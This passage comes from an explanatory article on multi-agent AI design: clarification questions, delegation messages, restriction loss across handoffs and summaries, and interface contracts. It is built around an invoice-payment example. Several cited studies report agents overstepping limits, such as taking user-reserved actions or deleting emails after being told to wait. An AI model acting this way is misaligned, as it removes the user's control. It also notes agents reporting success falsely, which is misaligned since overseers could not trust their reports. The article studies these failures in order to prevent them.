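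| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In three of the four harnesses, agents asked a question in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with a faulty instruction, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6 percent. Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing, but little when constraints were missing, because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it has never seen. Missing constraints are also the hardest fault to spot from outside, because the agents finished the work as often as they did with full instructions but broke the rules almost every time. If the payment agent's prompt doesn't mention the 10,000-euro limit, the orchestrator can't count on the agent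 to ask about it.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for running and maintaining software, and offers an explanation of which gaps lead to questions. When the target was missing, agents could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. When the purpose was vague, they had nothing specific to ask about and tended to guess or put the work off. Higher stakes didn't prompt questions either, since danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact. By this account, the payment agent would be fairly likely to ask which of two open invoices to pay, but not what "sort out the supplier" means, and a larger sum would make no difference.

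How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the harness. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in another harness, OpenCode, possibly because Codex has an explicit tool for asking the user. Telling the model in the prompt to ask when necessary is less effective. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They had to train a model to get better results.

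### What asking costs

Lin and colleagues tested questions between agents by adding a small model at every handoff to read the outgoing message, decide whether to ask a question and choose which agent to ask. In four multi-agent frameworks, this raised average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. On one framework's school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 93.3 to 94.9 percent, while time rose by 8 percent and cost by 4.9 percent. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised accuracy to 95.1 percent, but time rose by 29 percent and cost by 34 percent.

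The working agents all used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5, so GPT-5's questions could have given away part of the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy still rose to 94.6 percent when GPT-4o-mini asked the questions. Lin and colleagues also found that after one question, no further question seemed necessary in 82.5 percent of the cases where a message lacked data, but in only 58.3 percent of those with an unclear reference. This is a weaker standard than getting the correct answer.

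The theoretical case for asking is strongest when the sender doesn't know which of its facts the receiver needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent a table of K yes-or-no entries and told another which entry mattered. If the table's holder has to send one message without knowing the question, a reliable answer requires a number of bits proportional to K. If the other agent asks first, the question takes

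⌈log₂ K⌉ bits,

and the reply takes one. For a table of 64 entries, that is 7 bits in total. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when one agent asked first, compared with 74 when the table's holder simply sent as many entries as would fit.

The advantage disappeared when Chu and Shen packed the whole table into a compact code that fitted the limit. It also depended on the agents asking questions. A Gemma model left the query out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 in the setup without questions. An orchestrator should therefore include every fact the subagent might need when it can easily do so, and rely on questions only when there are too many relevant facts to send or it can't predict which ones will matter.

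Asking also requires an agent to recognise that another agent has the answer. *SHIELDA* (2025) describes a case where one agent had discovered that a service expected a phone number as the username. It didn't pass this on, and the supervisor agent kept submitting the wrong login details without asking. Even a good question may be ignored or answered wrongly. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) lists both among the errors in a two-agent puzzle.

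An agent need not stop all work while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) distinguishes information that an agent can find in existing records from information that only the person who delegated the task can provide, and has agents continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The payment agent could look up the supplier's account while it waits to learn which invoice to pay. In the paper's model, agents with more independent work may ask sooner, which puts more demand on the person answering. Agents can interrupt less often by asking several questions at once, as they did in the simulations of *Communication to Completion* (2025) once communication used up resources.

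### One instruction rewritten

Suppose the orchestrator tells the payment agent, "Please pay the approved invoice by Friday and make sure everything is in order." The payment agent must guess which invoice is meant, what shows that it was approved, what "in order" means and how much priority the deadline has. The version below uses Anthropic's four parts. It also states the success criteria and when to stop and report uncertainty, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends for every delegation. The orchestrator attaches the invoice and the record of the manager's approval.

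| Line in the new instruction | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Pay invoice 2291 from Halden Paper: 12,400.00 euros, tax included, in one transfer. | Payment of a different open invoice, or of the amount before tax |
| The manager approved this payment on 8 December. The approval record is attached. | Treating a note that says "approved" beside the supplier's name as approval of the payment |
| Take the account number only from the firm's own supplier records. | Payment to an account number that someone has slipped into an email or onto the invoice |
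| Don't contact the supplier or the manager. The orchestrator does both. | Two agents sending the same person duplicate or contradictory messages |
| The task is finished when the bank confirms that it has executed the transfer. | A report of success when the bank has only received the order |
| Return "paid" or "not paid", the bank's reference and any reason for not paying. Leave out the account number. | A vague report, or bank details in the orchestrator's context |
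| Aim to pay by Friday 11 December. If a check isn't complete by then, pay late. | Skipping a check to meet the deadline |
| If this message, the invoice and the approval record disagree about the supplier or the amount, don't pay. Report the difference and ask. | A silent guess, or obedience to a mistake in the instruction itself |

The extra text adds perhaps 200 tokens, which is few compared with the thousands an agent normally uses. Most of the effort is in finding the facts. An orchestrator that has to state whether tax is included may lack that information, but it is in a better position than the payment agent to get it before the payment.

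Every line in the table is also there to prevent a specific error, which is a reasonable test for whether to include it. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company of eleven agents with separate permissions, and they warn that a delegation message can cause failure by including too little or mislead its reader by including too much. The new instruction doesn't explain how to search the supplier records or in what order to make the checks, because the payment agent knows those tools better than the orchestrator does.

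### When the writer is wrong

An instruction can be precise and still be wrong. If the orchestrator writes "pay 12.40 euros" but the invoice is for a different amount, an agent that follows the instruction exactly will pay the wrong sum. An agent told only to pay the attached invoice might read the amount correctly. Detailed instructions replace the reader's judgment with the writer's, which is harmful when the reader is better informed.

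In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found this happening in web searches. They compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrator that had to delegate each search, asking both for facts such as the release years of books and the growth rates of economies. For facts from before the models' training ended, both designs averaged 77 percent correct. For later facts, the single agent scored 75 percent and the delegating system 66 percent.

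Some of the trouble came from details that the orchestrators added to their instructions. When GPT-5 delegated a question about an older book and specified the medium, such as a novel or a film, it named the right medium 93 percent of the time. For books published in 2026, which it couldn't know from training, it was right 6 percent of the time. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent returned the song's correct release year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question. Copying the user's wording without adding detail would have been safer.

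Cognition's manager agents prescribed methods for code they didn't know. The usual answer, and a good one, is for the writer to fix the goal and the limits but leave the method to the subagent. The orchestrator has read the user's request and knows the restrictions, while the subagent will see the code, records or search results. Anthropic's prompts for its research system similarly give agents general strategies rather than rigid rules, with explicit guardrails against runaway behaviour. Some choices that look like methods are really limits, however. For example, a payment agent may search the supplier records however it likes, but it may not take the account number from anywhere else.

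The reply doesn't address the song, because that mistake was in the goal. Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would also rule out useful additions. In another search, the orchestrator named the author of a book called *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right one. It may be better to quote the user's request word for word and mark any addition as a guess. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this, and their results with other prompt changes call for caution. Telling subagents to report web pages they couldn't open raised GPT-5's score on recent economic growth from 35 to 44 percent, still well below the 89 percent a single agent scored, and the same change lowered another model's score from 73 to 64 percent.

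The subagent also needs explicit permission to contradict its instruction, and even that may not be enough if it doesn't use what it finds. In one of the same searches, GPT-5 asked a subagent for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its final answer.

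## Keeping facts and restrictions intact when work changes hands

When one agent passes work to another, the receiver usually gets a summary as its only record of what the sender saw. It can't recover what the summary omits, and often can't tell that anything is missing. Attenuation is the loss or weakening of a fact or restriction as it passes through handoffs.

Suppose the manager in the invoice system writes, "Approved, 12,400 euros to Halden Paper, but hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery." The orchestrator tells the payment agent, "The manager has approved 12,400 euros to Halden Paper." This message is true but omits the instruction to hold the payment, and the payment agent has all it needs to make the transfer. As with the missing constraints in *AM-Bench*, nothing prompts the agent to ask, so the firm may not discover the mistake until the paper fails to arrive.

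### Facts survive where restrictions fade

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Facts Without Rules*. They wrote 36 scenarios from seven kinds of office work, such as scheduling, personnel and medical administration. Each scenario has a short conversation containing facts the next agent needs, sensitive information it doesn't need, and restrictions on how to use what was said. A restriction may limit who can receive a fact ("for the coordinator only"), forbid a disclosure, mark a fact as unconfirmed, or note that someone mentioned it in private.

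One language model wrote the handoff and another graded it. Each restriction scored 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The restriction survival score is the average of these scores, and the fact survival score is calculated the same way for facts. The grading model's labels matched human labels on 92 percent of a sample of 100 items.

| Model writing the handoff | Restrictions, no hard limit | Restrictions, 40 words | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
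|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.977 |
| A flagship model | | | 0.526 | 0.983 |

Fact survival was at least 0.97 at every length. At 25 words, the first three models dropped between 25 and 39 percent of the restrictions entirely, but none of the facts. Notes that someone had said something in private scored lowest, at 0.285 for GPT-5-mini and 0.075 for DeepSeek, although only 10 of the 72 restrictions were of this type.

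The conversations averaged 29 words, so the 25-word limit was only slightly shorter than the source. Without a hard limit, the models wrote handoffs longer than the conversations, and GPT-5-mini's were nearly four times as long. The high scores in the first column therefore come from messages that expanded on their source, whereas an agent summarising hours of work has to condense it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues also ran the test on 493 records of agent activity from PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark built by other researchers. Summaries about a fifth as long as those records scored 0.28 for restrictions and 0.95 for facts.

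The researchers tested whether the gap arises because models treat restrictions as background and facts as substance. They changed the label on the restrictions from "context" to "instructions" and left the content alone. The survival score moved by no more than about 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down. The cause of the gap remains unknown, and a more commanding label is not a dependable fix.

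### What a surviving restriction has to say

A restriction can also reach the next agent and still fail to protect the sensitive fact. In a second experiment, the next agent always received the fact, and only the wording of the restriction changed. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed the fact to people who weren't supposed to have it.

| Wording | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
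|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "X is confidential" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose X" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover exact phrases and known variants. A second detector that also caught paraphrases found more leaks, but leaks still dropped most steeply between "use discretion" and the polite request. The polite request names the act to avoid, while an agent told to use discretion has to work out what the speaker was worried about. Agents seldom supply a missing restriction. Of 40 handoffs written from conversations without any privacy cue, only three added one.

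Agents can also leak sensitive facts without a handoff. A single agent with the full conversation, including every restriction, leaked in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. In a matching test where an agent received the sensitive fact in a handoff with an explicit restriction, the counts were 2 and 1. A plainly stated rule is evidently more useful than the original text. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) saw a related effect from length alone. They asked a small model to solve arithmetic problems and finish with an answer line in a set format. With about 63,000 tokens of unrelated text in the context, it left out the line in 25.5 percent of responses, compared with none without the extra text. Its arithmetic was about as good in both cases.

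Wang, Goyal and colleagues also passed information through three handoffs in a row. When each agent could recall only part of the previous message, restriction survival fell by a further 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. When each agent received the whole previous message, the decline was too small to distinguish from zero. Leaks didn't rise steadily along the chain, because later messages sometimes lost the sensitive fact along with its restriction. A low leak count can therefore result from lost facts rather than preserved restrictions.

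When the only remedy was instructions in the prompt, 58 of 288 outputs leaked for GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 for DeepSeek. Software that deleted listed phrases from the handoff stopped every word-for-word leak, but two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 sampled outputs still revealed the information in other words. Attaching to each fact a list of the audiences allowed to receive it worked best, cutting leaks to 0 of 48 for both models without reducing task success.

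The researchers made that list by hand from the scenarios' answer key, so the result is an upper bound on what a list can achieve. When they reversed the permissions, leaks returned to 44 and 38 of 48. There were 2 and 3 leaks with 5 percent of the audience labels wrong, and 11 and 15 with 30 percent wrong. In the same comparison, an explicit sentence did about as well as the correct list. The information was protected when the restriction was present, specific and correct, and the list format had no clear advantage.

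### Too little caution, or too much

Handoffs can also lose facts, particularly those that matter only because of a rule. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents 100 variants of five customer checks at a simulated bank, whose policy specifies when to freeze an account or escalate a case. They compared a single agent, a pipeline of three agents (intake, research and decision), and an orchestrator whose subagents each had a few tools. The table shows how often an agent discovered a fact that was then lost in handoffs, in tasks where the fact had to cross two handoffs to reach the agent that needed it.

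| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros for the single agent are true by definition, since it makes no handoffs. With Qwen, the orchestrator's team discovered more of the relevant facts, 26 against 16, but only 4 of them came through the handoffs. The prompts had warned the agents that the receiver would see only their summary, but this wasn't enough for the weaker model.

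In two of the tasks, losing a fact led to opposite errors, too little escalation and too much. In the first, the customer's company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. The handoffs lost this fact in 8 of 10 cases, and the bank never screened the owner. In the second, the customer's name matches an entry on a list of politically exposed persons, such as senior officials, but the date of birth and nationality show that this is someone else. The handoffs lost the mismatch in 14 of 16 cases, and the deciding agent escalated a case that policy said to leave alone. In both tasks, the agent that broke the policy acted sensibly on the information it received. An instruction to escalate whenever in doubt would help with the first error but make the second more common.

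The counts are small, and neither model was at the frontier. The scoring program also looked for specific tokens in the handoffs, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison (1.3 percent) completed the task with the right escalation and no critical violation, and the single agent also failed nearly every time. The experiment is good evidence about where facts get lost, but it doesn't show that a bank would be safe using a single agent.

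*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results that complicate Li and Wang's suggestion that better models may shrink the problem. It uses 600 office tasks that ask agents to prepare work but reserve certain actions for the user. For example, an agent may draft a batch of payments but not issue them. In teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, the restriction was weak or missing by the time the work reached the acting agent in 44.7 percent of runs, compared with 1.2 percent in teams of the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Even so, the all-Sol teams took a reserved action in only 1.0 percent of tasks. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the figure was 24.9 percent.

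A single language model judged whether each restriction had survived, so the loss rates are less certain than the action counts, which came from ordinary code. Still, putting a strong model in charge of cheap workers, an obvious way to save money, combined Sol's loose restatements with workers that lacked Sol's restraint. In all the supervised designs, more than seven in ten losses happened at the first handoff.

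### The same loss inside one agent

Agents that compact their own history can lose restrictions in the same way. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies "side constraints", instructions about how to do a task that stay in force in later turns. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when told only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions. The summary had dropped the restriction in 28 of the 30.

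Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number to 13, but a lot of email was still lost. In one session, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam. That kind of change may explain why repeating the restriction wasn't enough.

It is much less clear how often compaction drops restrictions. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted restrictions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the summaries kept only 17 percent of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that the summaries kept 81 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from the test material, since inserted restrictions have little to do with the conversation around them, whereas a programmer's constraints are usually about the program. But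 Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issue reports, and no summariser kept more than 28.6 percent, so the material can't explain the whole difference. They mostly used small open models, and the one commercial model they tried kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the material.

For current coding tools, the figure from real sessions is probably the better guide. The summaries in those sessions still lost many restrictions, including 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of statements about what to leave alone, but only 6.2 percent of requirements for features.

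### Sending the full transcript

The most direct remedy is to send the next agent the full history. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested this by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks. A second agent then took over the partly changed code with no history, the full log, free-form notes or notes with fixed fields. The first prompt was about 87,000 characters long with the full log and about 10,000 with either kind of notes.

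Despite its length, the full log reduced total prompt tokens by 50 to 59 percent compared with no history, because the second agent spent less time rediscovering what the first had done. Notes reduced them by 42 to 63 percent. The full log also raised success rates by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, while notes clearly raised them for only one of the three models that took over. These tasks were short enough for the log to fit, but KC and Budathoki expect replaying the whole history to become impractical on longer work.

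A full history can also hinder the next agent if the agent that wrote it was on the wrong track. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheap and an expensive model in the middle of software tasks, keeping the code edits and varying only the history. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost.

| Switch | Full history | Summary by the first model | No history |
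|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2%, $1.61 | 71.8%, $0.75 | 72.4%, $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5%, $0.36 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 79.7%, $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 60.9%, $0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0%, $0.41 | 79.8%, $0.43 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Withholding the previous model's history gave the best results when the stronger model took over and the worst when the weaker model did. On the tasks that switched from Haiku to Opus, Opus working alone from the start solved 79.2 percent for $0.72, a higher success rate at a lower cost than any kind of handoff.

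This seems to contradict Yan's experience at Cognition, where a cheap model got better advice from a strong one after sharing its full context, but the jobs are different. An adviser answers one question about the work so far, while Ganz and colleagues had the stronger model take over the work. Their tasks also came from written issue reports, so the history contained little about the user's wishes that the second model couldn't get elsewhere. If a user had set restrictions during a long conversation, dropping the history would have removed them too.

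Sending everything has a cost in privacy as well, as with the account number in the payment agent's transcript.

### Sending a summary with a way back to the source

A summary loses information but spares the receiver a long context. Anchan and Sen work out when this trade is worthwhile. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that losses at successive steps add up. Suppose the loss per step grows by λ for every token in the context, each step adds k tokens, a summary takes s tokens, and each handoff causes an extra loss h. The choice is then between one agent that carries its whole history through L steps and a chain of L agents that do one step each.

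By step t, the single agent is carrying k(t − 1) more tokens than a fresh agent would. Over the whole task this costs it λkL(L − 1)/2. The chain makes L − 1 handoffs and pays h + λs for each, since the summary also takes up space. The chain is therefore better when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, λ is 0.000005, k is 400, s is 300 and h is 0.02, so a handoff spoils the work about 2 percent of the time. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so the chain does better from 22 steps onwards. They also ran a real test in which a 20-billion-parameter model reconciled ledgers, with a new agent every five steps. From separate measurements of λ and h, they predicted that the chain would start to do better at 10 steps. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test anything shorter than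 20 steps, so the predicted crossover point is unconfirmed.

In the formula, much also depends on h. If a handoff carries the complete state of the task, h is close to zero and even short tasks can be worth splitting. A handoff can do this in a puzzle where the state is the position of every disk. In office work, the state includes whatever the manager said about the delivery, and someone has to recognise that as part of the state before including it in the message.

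A pointer to the source lets the receiving agent recover details that a summary omits. The orchestrator can summarise the approval in a line and attach a link to the manager's message. KC and Budathoki's notes come close to this, because they listed the changed files and the last test command, and the second agent could inspect the code itself. It was also prompted to treat the notes as evidence and verify them. The pointer adds few tokens, but following it takes another tool call and more reading. It also works better for missing facts than for missing restrictions. A payment agent that needs the due date knows to look for it, but nothing in "the manager has approved 12,400 euros" gives it a reason to open the link and check for restrictions.

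Software can instead check for gaps before it releases the message. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of the facts each agent must receive and records which have arrived and which the receiver has used. The software can repair a gap by, for example, asking the sender or adding a fact that the receiver has overlooked. It makes a repair only if that kind of repair helped often enough in earlier trials, and it restores the original message if the repair fails a check. On a test of shared problem-solving, this raised success from 63.3 to 75.6 percent with one model and from 68.9 to 77.8 percent with another. With the second model, it used only 2.0 percent more tokens.

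Selectiveness was essential because repairing every apparent gap reduced the first model's success to 56.7 percent, below where it started. In the trials, 87.5 percent of the repairs that the software would have skipped made no difference to the outcome. Adding overlooked facts helped often enough in those trials to be worthwhile, but asking the sender didn't with either model. Some of these estimates rest on very few cases, one of them on only six. The method can also detect a missing restriction only if someone included it in the list of required facts.

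### Carrying restrictions separately

Summaries preserve facts fairly well but restrictions badly, so a designer can leave the facts to the summary and pass the restrictions separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any side constraint to a list, which the software appended to the summary after compaction. Between 90.3 and 95.1 percent of the constraints survived, and the agent chose the compliant option in 93.4 to 96.3 percent of two-way questions, up from about 54 percent, which is close to chance. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, extracting the constraints took 0.03 seconds when there was one user message and at most 13 seconds when there were hundreds. The method covers only what the user types, so it would miss the manager's condition about delivery if that reached the orchestrator through an email tool.

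Xu and colleagues compared two ways of keeping restrictions in force across a team of agents. In both, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a rule for each tool that allows the team to use it now, allows it only after approval or forbids it. The first method stores these rules outside the team and checks every tool call against them. The second passes the rules from agent to agent, and each agent may tighten them for the next but never loosen them.

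Checking against the original request reduced forbidden actions for every model, lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall, and increased token use by 6.6 to 19.3 percent. Sending the rules down the chain stopped forbidden actions completely, but it blocked up to 54.5 percent of required calls, lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points, and increased token use by 16.2 to 42.0 percent. The agents passing on the rules couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they made the rules too strict. The experiment approved every confirmation request automatically, so the 1.6-point drop doesn't account for the time a person would take to answer.

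Both successful methods take facts and restrictions directly from the user's messages and let no intermediate agent rewrite them. They are weakest at the first reading, because a restriction that the extracting model overlooks is missing from every later check. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Signed but Not Safe* that signing the list protects it from tampering in transit but not from mistakes made before it was signed.

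For the Halden Paper invoice, the three options can go into one message because each part is short. A summary gives the supplier, amount and due date, with a link to the invoice and the manager's reply in case the payment agent needs to check them. The manager's condition, "hold the payment until the warehouse confirms delivery," goes word for word in its own field, which adds about a dozen tokens. The full transcript is worth sending only if the payment agent stops partway and another has to finish its work, since the new agent would have to check whether the first had already sent the payment order to the bank.

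## Writing an interface contract

The payment agent will receive the manager's condition in a separate field only if the system's builders required handoffs to include one. An interface contract records such decisions before the first run. Part of it is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the type of each. The rest covers what field types can't express, such as which approvals must exist, which results are acceptable and what the agent must never do.

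*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets out a method for writing such contracts, expanded from a guide in Microsoft's Azure Architecture Center. The method adapts Meyer's design by contract to components that may behave differently each time they run. It is useful as a careful list of what to write down, but nobody has measured how much it improves an agent. Song tested one small program that contained no language model, and made up the numbers in a second case study to illustrate the idea.

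### The parts of a contract

A contract begins with the name and type of every input field. Types can prevent some misreadings. If the amount is a whole number of cents, a later agent has no comma or point to misinterpret, but an agent that has already misread "12.400" will still fill in the wrong number.

Preconditions are what must be true before the agent starts, including who is asking and with what authority. If any precondition fails, the agent should refuse the request.

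Song adds required evidence, meaning the records an agent must consult and how recent they must be. An ordinary routine receives its inputs from the caller, but an agent has to look for facts itself and can answer without finding them. For example, a payment agent can report success without ever opening the supplier record.

The next part lists acceptable outcomes. A test of an ordinary function usually compares the result with one expected value, which works badly for agents. Two good runs may consult the records in a different order and word their reports differently. The right result also depends on what the agent finds, since it should pay if the paper has arrived and refuse if it hasn't. Song therefore defines the postcondition as a set of outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. In Song's test program, two data centres with 1,000 and 500 kilowatts to spare must take on 1,300 kilowatts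 between them. If a and b are the amounts each one takes, the acceptable set is

A = { (a, b) : a + b = 1,300, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1,000, 0 ≤ b ≤ 500 }.

Both (1,000, 300) and (800, 500) belong to it. The test checks only the total and the limits, so either split passes.

If the outcomes a contract allows include refusal, an agent could satisfy the contract by refusing everything. The contract should therefore state which circumstances justify each outcome. Song also counts and limits avoidable abstentions, where the agent had the evidence and authority to act but didn't.

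Prohibitions apply whatever the outcome. Song requires agents to obey them in every repeated trial, while a quality target might only need to be met in 95 percent of trials. It also helps to specify how firmly each prohibition must hold. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: the prohibition is stated in the prompt, code checks that the model complied, or the model lacks the means to disobey. An agent without an email tool can't email the supplier, whatever is in its prompt.

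A budget limits how much the agent may use. In late 2025, two agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and the team found out from a bill for $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount this case to argue for contracts that limit tokens, tool calls, money and time. When an orchestrator with budget B delegates work, the budgets b₁, …, bₙ of its subagents must satisfy

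b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

One suggestion is to reserve 10 to 15 percent of the token budget for coordination and surprises. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and a 10 percent reserve, three subagents with equal shares would each get 30,000 tokens.

Ye and Tan tested limits on tokens and revisions using 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. One pair of agents had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while the other had six rounds and no token limit. Average use was 90 percent lower with the tighter limits, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606. The standard deviation without a token limit was about 73,000 tokens, so a few runs with very high token use probably account for much of the saving. The pair with tighter limits solved 37 problems and the other pair solved 42. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule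 out a real loss.

An agent can also exceed its token budget, because the software gets a model call's token count only after the call ends. The software can block the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the budget. In another of their experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

The contract must also cover what happens when the agent can't finish. Song has the agent abstain when evidence is missing or contradictory, escalate when an accountable person should decide, and ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous. With a single "failed" status, the orchestrator couldn't tell which of these it had to deal with.

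Finally, the contract needs a version and an owner. Someone responsible for the business decision approves the rules, and an engineer maintains the tests. Each rule has a number that never changes, even after the rule is retired, so that old tests and records still point to the right one. Prompts and tool names refer to the contract's rules but stay out of the contract itself, so an engineer can rewrite a prompt without reopening an argument about what the agent is for.

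### Missing evidence and a verified negative

Before paying invoice 2291, the payment agent should check that the firm hasn't already paid it. If a search of the payment history returns nothing, and the history covers every payment the firm makes, that is good evidence that the invoice is unpaid. If the history covers only one of the firm's two banks, or the database failed to respond, the agent has learned very little. An agent that treats all three cases as "no earlier payment" will eventually pay an invoice twice.

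Song's contracts give each required item one of four labels: resolved with a value, searched for but not found, lookup failed, or out of date. If a required item isn't resolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and must name what is missing. The contract's owner decides whether "not found" counts as a verified negative, because that depends on how complete the source is.

The data centre program shows how easily code can confuse missing data with zero. It had to place 600 kilowatts, but the first centre's record was missing and the second had room for only 400. One version used a common programming shorthand that replaces a missing value with zero, so it reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that might not exist. The version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the centre whose record was missing. When the first centre really had no room, both versions correctly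 reported the shortage. The test involved no language model, so it doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake. But it shows that ordinary code between agents can introduce the error, and the output "shortage: 200" gives a model no sign that the figure may be wrong.

### Contracts for the system, the agents and the handoffs

Agents can each do their own job properly and still produce a bad result together, so Song writes contracts at several levels. A system contract covers the final result, the total budget and the prohibitions that apply everywhere. An agent contract covers one agent's responsibility, tools and output. An interaction contract covers a handoff, including what the message must contain and what happens if no reply comes. A fourth kind governs changes to the agents themselves. The system contract comes first, and interaction contracts go wherever responsibility, evidence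 or permissions change hands. Contracts that hold separately may not hold in combination, depending on how the agents' failures are related.

Three rules govern handoffs. The first is that a subagent may do only what both its parent and the original caller may do. If a clerk can order payments of up to 5,000 euros, the payment agent can pay no more than that on the clerk's request, even if the orchestrator can normally order more. Ordinary software works out the permitted actions at each handoff, so an orchestrator that makes a mistake or is manipulated can't add to them by claiming extra permissions in a message.

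This rule makes sense if authority means permission to have something done. In the invoice system, the orchestrator may order the payment even though it can't see bank details or make transfers. Read literally, the rule would forbid this system, because the subagent can do both.

Another rule requires each message to separate verified facts, unverified guesses and known gaps in the evidence, and the receiver must check a guess before treating it as a fact. This would have helped in the search for *The Night We Met* if GPT-5 had labelled "song" as a guess. The rule works only when the sender correctly identifies its guesses.

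The remaining rule is that subagents propose changes and one named owner decides on each. An owner could have settled the rounding convention that the agents in *When Agents Coordinate* never agreed on. Song's handoffs also carry a request number, so software can recognise a repeated request and avoid making the same payment twice.

### How existing programs compare

Most agent programs have no written contract, and missing checks leave no trace in the code, so it is hard to say what the programs lack. Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. They worked out what each program ought to check without letting the code influence their answer.

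For each call, one agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, but not how the program did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to list ways the call could fail and propose constraints to prevent them. Each constraint had to prevent a failure that could occur, allow every legitimate result and cover something the others didn't. A third agent listed the constraints that the code enforced, and a fourth compared them with the proposed ones. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments during this process and corrected errors.

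The programs failed to meet 63 percent of the 2,699 expected constraints. Only 15 percent were missing. Another 39 percent were partial, usually because the program checked the right property for only some values or paths. The rest conflicted with the code, or the code applied them too late or too weakly. Constraints on what the program accepts after the call were unmet most often, at 72 percent. Ten patterns cover nearly all the gaps.

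| Gap | Number | Systems affected, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The program makes the call without checking its inputs | 330 | 34 |
| It accepts the reply's content unchecked | 253 | 34 |
| It checks only part of the reply's format | 249 | 32 |
| The prompt leaves part of the task unstated | 242 | 32 |
| It treats an invalid reply or an error as a normal result | 146 | 30 |
| It runs the proposed action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 28 |
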